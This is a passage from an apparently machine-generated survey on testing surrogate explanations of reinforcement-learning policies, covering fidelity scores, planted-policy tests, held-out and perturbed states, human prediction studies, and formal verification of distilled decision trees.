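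Eshbaugh used the third dataset, on house prices in California, to test what happens when the inputs change. The models were trained on the middle 80% of incomes and tested on all incomes. In the middle range, λ was about 0.65, and the surrogate's typical error was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. In the top 10%, λ was almost the same, but the surrogate's error was 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the network. Fidelity therefore did not show that the network had become less accurate than the surrogate.

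The linearity score also applies directly to policies with continuous actions, where it again depends on the test states. For the cart controller that applies a force of −2x, limited to between −1 and 1, the score is 1 for positions between −0.5 and 0.5, about 0.95 between −1 and 1, and 0.86 between −2 and 2. Over the widest range, the fitted slope is wrong near the target by a factor of almost three, even though a score of 0.86 sounds high.

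The comparison with a directly trained model also applies to policies, with a linear policy trained on the task's reward as the counterpart. If that policy earns as much as the linear surrogate, the surrogate's return isn't evidence that the surrogate captured anything particular to the network. CartPole is an obvious place to try this, because several different linear rules earn the maximum return there.

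Error figures for house-price estimates can't be interpreted the same way for a policy, because a bad action changes the next state, while a bad price estimate has no effect on the next house. An unexplained remainder of 8% could be harmless in a policy, or it could contain the few actions that prevent a crash.

### Planted answers

A stricter test uses a policy whose correct explanation is known in advance. If the method returns a different explanation, researchers know it is wrong, even if it scores well. The formula search by Yuasa and colleagues found the correct explanation in some of its runs, and Chiu's anchors recovered most of the rules behind five alarms.

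A researcher could easily test SILVER by choosing the four weights of a linear rule for CartPole, running the rule, and checking whether SILVER recovers the weights from the rule's behaviour.

Researchers could test the temporal methods on two policies built to differ in a known way, such as whether they defend their own flag. They could also include a policy that no candidate explanation fits, to see whether the methods report a poor fit or return a wrong explanation with high confidence.

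Success on planted policies is necessary but not sufficient, because a network trained on an ordinary reward may not have such a neat description.

### New states, new seeds and human predictions

Testing a surrogate on held-out data shows whether it has merely memorised its training states. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, measures fidelity on 20,000 state-action pairs excluded from the trees' training data. Successive states in an episode are often nearly identical, so the test is too easy if a random split puts one in the training set and the next in the test set. Holding out whole episodes avoids this.

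Testing on perturbed states shows whether an explanation still matches the policy slightly outside the states the policy usually visits. ORCAID adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to its training states, whose features range from 0 to 1. Researchers could also increase the noise gradually during testing and plot the fidelity at each level. A sudden drop would show how far outside familiar states a reader can trust the rules.

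Repeated training shows how much of an explanation is due to chance, but researchers need to vary the surrogate and the target policy separately. Fitting several surrogates to one target shows whether the method is stable, while training several targets shows whether the explanation applies to the training algorithm in general or only to one network. ORCAID's experiments do both, but the nine runs for each task use only three independent policies, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be.

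None of these tests shows whether a person learns anything from the explanation. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures this with a study of which explanations help people predict a policy's behaviour. Qian and Zhao's study tested only whether people could read the surrogate.

A good prediction test would include states where the surrogate and the target disagree. A person who perfectly follows a surrogate with 83% fidelity will predict the target correctly in 83% of typical states, but that average doesn't show that every error comes from the explanation. The test also needs a control group without the explanation, because people can often guess what a competent player would do.

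### Proofs about a surrogate

Formal verification can prove that a policy satisfies a property in every possible run, not just in tested runs. This is difficult for large neural networks. Decision trees are easier to verify because each leaf applies one simple rule to a region with flat boundaries, so a solver can check all the regions.

Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified Pong, where the player must keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test runs, but the solver found that the tree could still lose. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. They added a node that chooses a safer action there, and the solver proved in less than five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the problem.

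The original network didn't lose from that starting position, so the mistake was in the tree. The proof applies only to the repaired tree, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether the network loses from some other position. Someone who deploys the network and uses the tree only as an explanation therefore doesn't get the guarantee.

Proofs also depend on a model of the environment. For CartPole, the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. In a related test, both the tree and the network earned the maximum return, but neither was stable in the stricter sense of always returning the system to its resting point.

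A proof about the surrogate extends to the target if there is a bound on how much their outputs differ. Suppose a cart moves by 0.1 times the applied force at each step, and the surrogate applies a force of −2x, where x is the cart's position relative to the centre. The cart's distance from the centre then shrinks by a fifth per step, so a cart that starts within 0.5 of the centre stays there. If the target's force never differs from the surrogate's by more than 0.1, the target's cart also stays within 0.5, because from the edge it moves to at most 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.41. The surrogate also brings the cart ever closer to the centre, but the bound guarantees only that the target's cart ends up within about 0.05 of it. A small average error wouldn't guarantee either result, because the target might still differ greatly from the surrogate in one dangerous state.

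With discrete actions, agreement over whole episodes gives a similar argument. As long as the target takes the same actions as a surrogate that is proven safe, the proof covers its run. The probability that the target does something unsafe in an episode is therefore at most the probability that the two disagree at least once. If they agreed at every step of 200 independent episodes, we could be 95% confident that the probability of a disagreement in an episode is below 1.5%. A fidelity of 99% gives no such assurance, because it corresponds to an average of one disagreement in an episode of 100 steps.

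The decision trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* each have about 1,800 branching nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A larger tree can follow the policy more closely, which reduces the mismatch that a proof has to account for, and a solver can still check it. But no person will read 4,200 conditions, so the best surrogate for verification may be useless as an explanation.

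In PriTL, Roy and colleagues compute the probability of a formula under the target policy itself, so the result applies to the real policy, provided that the Markov chain describes the environment correctly.
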